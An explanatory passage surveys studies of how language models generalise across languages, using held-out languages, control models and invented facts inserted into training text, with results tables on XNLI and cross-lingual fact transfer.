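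*Fair Fact-Checking* tests whether a simple classifier, trained on a model's internal activity before it answers, can tell true claims from false ones. If the classifier succeeds where the model's answers fail, that activity contained the information but the answers didn't reflect it.

### Withholding a language, a task or a fact

Researchers get stronger evidence of generalisation by controlling what a model learns. If they teach it a task only in English and it can then do the task in Swahili, some of what it learned in English has carried over.

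*Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only Models* (2025) compares an encoder trained on a set of tasks in English with one trained on the same tasks in 25 languages. On XNLI, the English version reached 95.1% of the multilingual version's performance. That ratio includes the points a model would get by guessing, so the share of ability that carried over is somewhat lower. The English version's data also included a translation task, which gave it some training in connecting languages.

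Withholding a whole language from training is harder than withholding a task. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* left NLI out of the tasks used to train BLOOMZ, then tested the model on XNLI, including languages its developers had never meant to include in training. Accuracy rose in all of them. But when the researchers searched part of the original training text, they found small amounts of these languages. Thai made up 0.006% of it, which would be about 20 million tokens in total if the rest of the text was similar.

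Even that small amount of text may matter, since Yu and colleagues greatly improved intent classification in five African languages with similarly little text, repeated five times. The BLOOMZ researchers suggest that a model might beat chance on XNLI with little or no understanding of the language.

*Understanding BLOOM* (2022) trained models on English XNLI pairs and tested them in German, which BLOOM's developers had left out of its training data. GPT-2, whose training text was meant to be only English, did better than BLOOM, which had trained on 46 languages. A score in a withheld language may therefore depend more on stray training text in that language, or on its resemblance to English, than on general multilingual skill.

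A control model can help to measure generalisation across languages. *PolyRoute* (2026) withheld Tamil, Bengali, Korean and Arabic from part of the training for a classification task, then tested two kinds of model on 103 items in those languages. One was a pretrained multilingual model. The other only counted short sequences of text and had no earlier training, so it had no way to connect a Tamil word to an English one.

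| Model | Four languages withheld (%) | Four languages included (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained multilingual model | 90.3 | 93.2 |
| Sequence-counting model | 74.8 | 93.2 |

The two models are equally accurate when the training includes all the languages, but the pretrained one is 15.5 points ahead when some are left out. That lead is good evidence of generalisation, and the equal scores in the last column alone would not have shown it. The four languages were not completely withheld, because the rest of the training data contained 31 to 34 short texts in each.

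Holding out one language at a time can also show which training helps. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* compares XLM-R trained on a word-sense task in English alone with XLM-R trained on the same number of examples from a mixture of languages that excludes the test language. Training on English alone gave slightly better results in German, French and Chinese, with a larger gap in one of the two French tests (84.1% against 79.0%). Transfer to a new language therefore didn't depend on training on the task in many others.

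Inventing facts gives researchers the tightest control, because they know a model can't have seen those facts anywhere else. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text in two languages, into which they had inserted 2,048 invented facts, such as "a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles". They varied how often each fact appeared in each language, then measured how much one appearance in the other language helped, as a percentage of how much one in the question's language helped. A value of 100% would mean that seeing a fact in Arabic helped a model answer an English question as much as seeing it in English.

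| Training languages | 360 million parameters (%) | 7 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| English and Russian | 1.9 | – |
| English and a copy of English | −2.6 | −1.5 |

The small negative values are noise around zero. In the last row, both languages are English, but the second is a copy with its own set of tokens, so the model has no built-in sign that "dog" in one is the same word as "dog" in the other. It learned the same structure separately in each copy, without connecting the matching words. Such a model could score equally well in both languages and still be unable to use a fact in one that it had learned in the other.

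The value rose to 82.7% when Gaber and colleagues made each pair of matching tokens share half of the numbers that represent them. Replacing Arabic words with their English dictionary equivalents raised it only to 12.6%, so separate tokens are not the only obstacle to generalisation between real languages.

*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) found a similar split in small models trained on artificial facts. One model recalled facts perfectly in the language it had learned them in. In the other language, it recalled some kinds of facts perfectly, such as years, but not others, such as cities.

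Text that links languages can improve transfer between them. Han and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of English and Chinese. When a tenth of the text was Chinese, replacing 10 billion tokens with English passages and their Chinese translations raised performance in Chinese to that of a model trained on equal amounts of both languages. Replacing 40 billion tokens brought little further improvement and sometimes reduced performance.

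Inference depends less on memory than factual recall does, so it can transfer well between languages even when facts don't. XLM-R does well in most XNLI languages after training on English pairs alone, so much of that skill carries over. Nobody has yet run the NLI equivalent of the invented-fact experiment, which would involve teaching a model a new kind of inference in one language and testing it in another.
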